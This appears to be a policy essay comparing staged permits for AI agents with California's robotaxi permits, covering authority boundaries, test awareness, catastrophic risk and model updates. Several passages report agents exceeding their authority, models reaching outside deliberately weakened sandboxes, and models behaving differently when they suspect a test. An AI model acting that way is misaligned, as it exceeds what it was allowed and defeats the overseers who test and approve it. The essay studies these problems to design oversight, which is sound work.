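An AI agent's task can lack the clear boundary that a sign marks at a freeway entrance. For example, the instruction "sort out the supplier invoices" leaves it unclear whether the agent may email a supplier, change a payment date or look through a colleague's files.

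Agents often exceed their authority in such situations. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and based test scenarios on them. Two kinds of scenario involve an attack, and the rest involve ordinary pressures an agent might face at work. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside their authority in 19.2% of test runs.

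Anthropic has measured how often its models stay within a boundary they could cross. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These rates depend heavily on the test. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases in deliberately tempting scenarios, although misaligned behaviour had become much rarer.

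Models can therefore get much better at staying within a boundary, but a firm still shouldn't rely on them to do so. At a rate of 3.1%, an agent that met 1,000 such openings would use about 31. Everyday work should present far fewer openings, because the testers created these on purpose.

The firm can answer much of this objection by choosing a boundary that another computer can check and requiring approval for anything unclear. This works for payments, but much less well for an agent that uses a whole computer as an employee would, because most of the job would be unclear and need approval.

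### Models that recognise tests

Driverless cars are road-tested in the same traffic they will drive in once in service, but many tests of AI models use invented situations, and a model may detect that they are invented. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a possible test influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean test record will make it look safer than it is.

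This is a good reason to prefer evidence from real work, with planted test cases that look like the rest of the work. But a capable model may also detect that a person is approving its actions and behave differently once the approvals stop. Test miles with a safety driver have a milder version of this problem. Unannounced checks after the approvals end would help, if each action is small enough that finding a problem afterwards is acceptable.

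### Rare, catastrophic harm

Staged permits let a regulator learn from failures while few people are exposed to them. This doesn't work for an agent that might help build a biological weapon or shut down a hospital network, because a single failure could harm many people.

A long clean record doesn't solve this. A million tasks without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three per million. If agents did a million tasks a day, that could still mean three disasters a day. The record also may not apply to the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

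The daily cap resolves this objection for an invoice agent, because the firm knows in advance the most it can lose in a day. If nobody can set such a cap, permission should not be based on a good record.

### The missing human benchmark

Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because the police record crashes and governments estimate mileage. Few offices keep similar records of their clerks' mistakes, so an AI agent's error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be better or worse than that of the people it replaces.

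The firm can create its own benchmark during the approval stage by sending the same planted invoices to clerks who work without the agent and comparing the results. This is easier than measuring human driving, although it covers only one firm. California grants permits without such a benchmark. A firm mainly needs to know whether it can afford the errors, which it can calculate from its own losses.

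### Copies that fail together

A thousand agents running on the same model may share one weakness, unlike human clerks, who make different mistakes. Waymo's cars can share a weakness too, as their freeway failures showed. California still allowed the fleet to operate and could restrict all of it with one order. Because the cars share a system, one repair can also improve all of them.

Copies of a model don't always fail at the same moment. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. This variation prevents some simultaneous failures, but it also means a firm can't clear a model by watching one copy behave well.

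The objection is stronger when many firms use the same model. Waymo can see all its cars and stop them, but a firm can't see that another firm's agent made the same mistake an hour ago. Incident reports would have to reach the model's developer quickly, and the developer would need a way to warn the other firms or restrict the model for all of them.

### Slow reviews and frequent releases

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. All three came out within 70 days, while the CPUC took 198 days to approve Waymo's latest expansion. If a regulator took that long to review each model, newer models would always be out before it finished.

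Waymo updates its software often, but California's permit covers driving conditions, not each update. A permit for an AI agent could likewise cover the agent's work and its limits, and require a retest whenever the model changes. The firm could keep using the old model until the new one passes.

Retests are important because a new model can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Sandbox violations fell between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but behaviour can also get worse. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. A firm that upgraded without a retest might not learn about such a change until it caused trouble.

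### Agents for narrow commercial work

Staged permission carries over well to an agent that does one kind of commercial work. The firm can define the agent's limits in terms that a bank or server can check, collect thousands of cases within months, cap its losses and withdraw one permission at a time. *Separating Capability from Permission* expects most real-world agents to stay in the lowest three of its five levels, where people still give instructions or supervise the work.

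A state permit for every such agent would be excessive, because the firm usually bears most of the loss from its own invoices. The case for outside approval is stronger when the agent handles other people's money or health. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a version for medicine in which permission applies to a particular task and action within a workflow. Each permitted action has recorded operating conditions and a safety case, and the hospital can downgrade or suspend it if those conditions fail. The paper also stresses that more autonomy is optional. If a doctor's approval takes ten seconds and prevents a serious mistake, there may be no good reason to remove it.

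### Highly capable general agents

The case is different for an agent that can write and run code, use most websites and direct other agents. Nobody can list everything it might do, it may recognise when it is being tested, and the worst harm it could cause has no obvious limit. A good record on ordinary tasks shouldn't qualify it to take irreversible actions that could hurt many people.

Limits on access are still useful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The company had earlier widened access to Mythos 5's defensive abilities by giving users specific outputs, such as a patch for a security flaw, without direct access to the model (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities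 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). These limits resemble an ODD because they restrict what a very capable system can do and for whom.

But Anthropic sets these limits itself and decides when the evidence is good enough to loosen them, whereas in California a regulator makes that kind of decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks most of Anthropic's decisions of this kind turn out well, but asks how much higher Mythos 5.2 would have had to score to cross the company's next threshold for biological risk.

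For general agents, a second authority therefore matters more than a long record. It should set its thresholds before it sees the results, as Waymo's Safety Board does with its targets. Until researchers can show how these agents behave when they don't suspect a test, a person should approve each of their most dangerous actions, and controls outside the agent should block any that the person hasn't approved.
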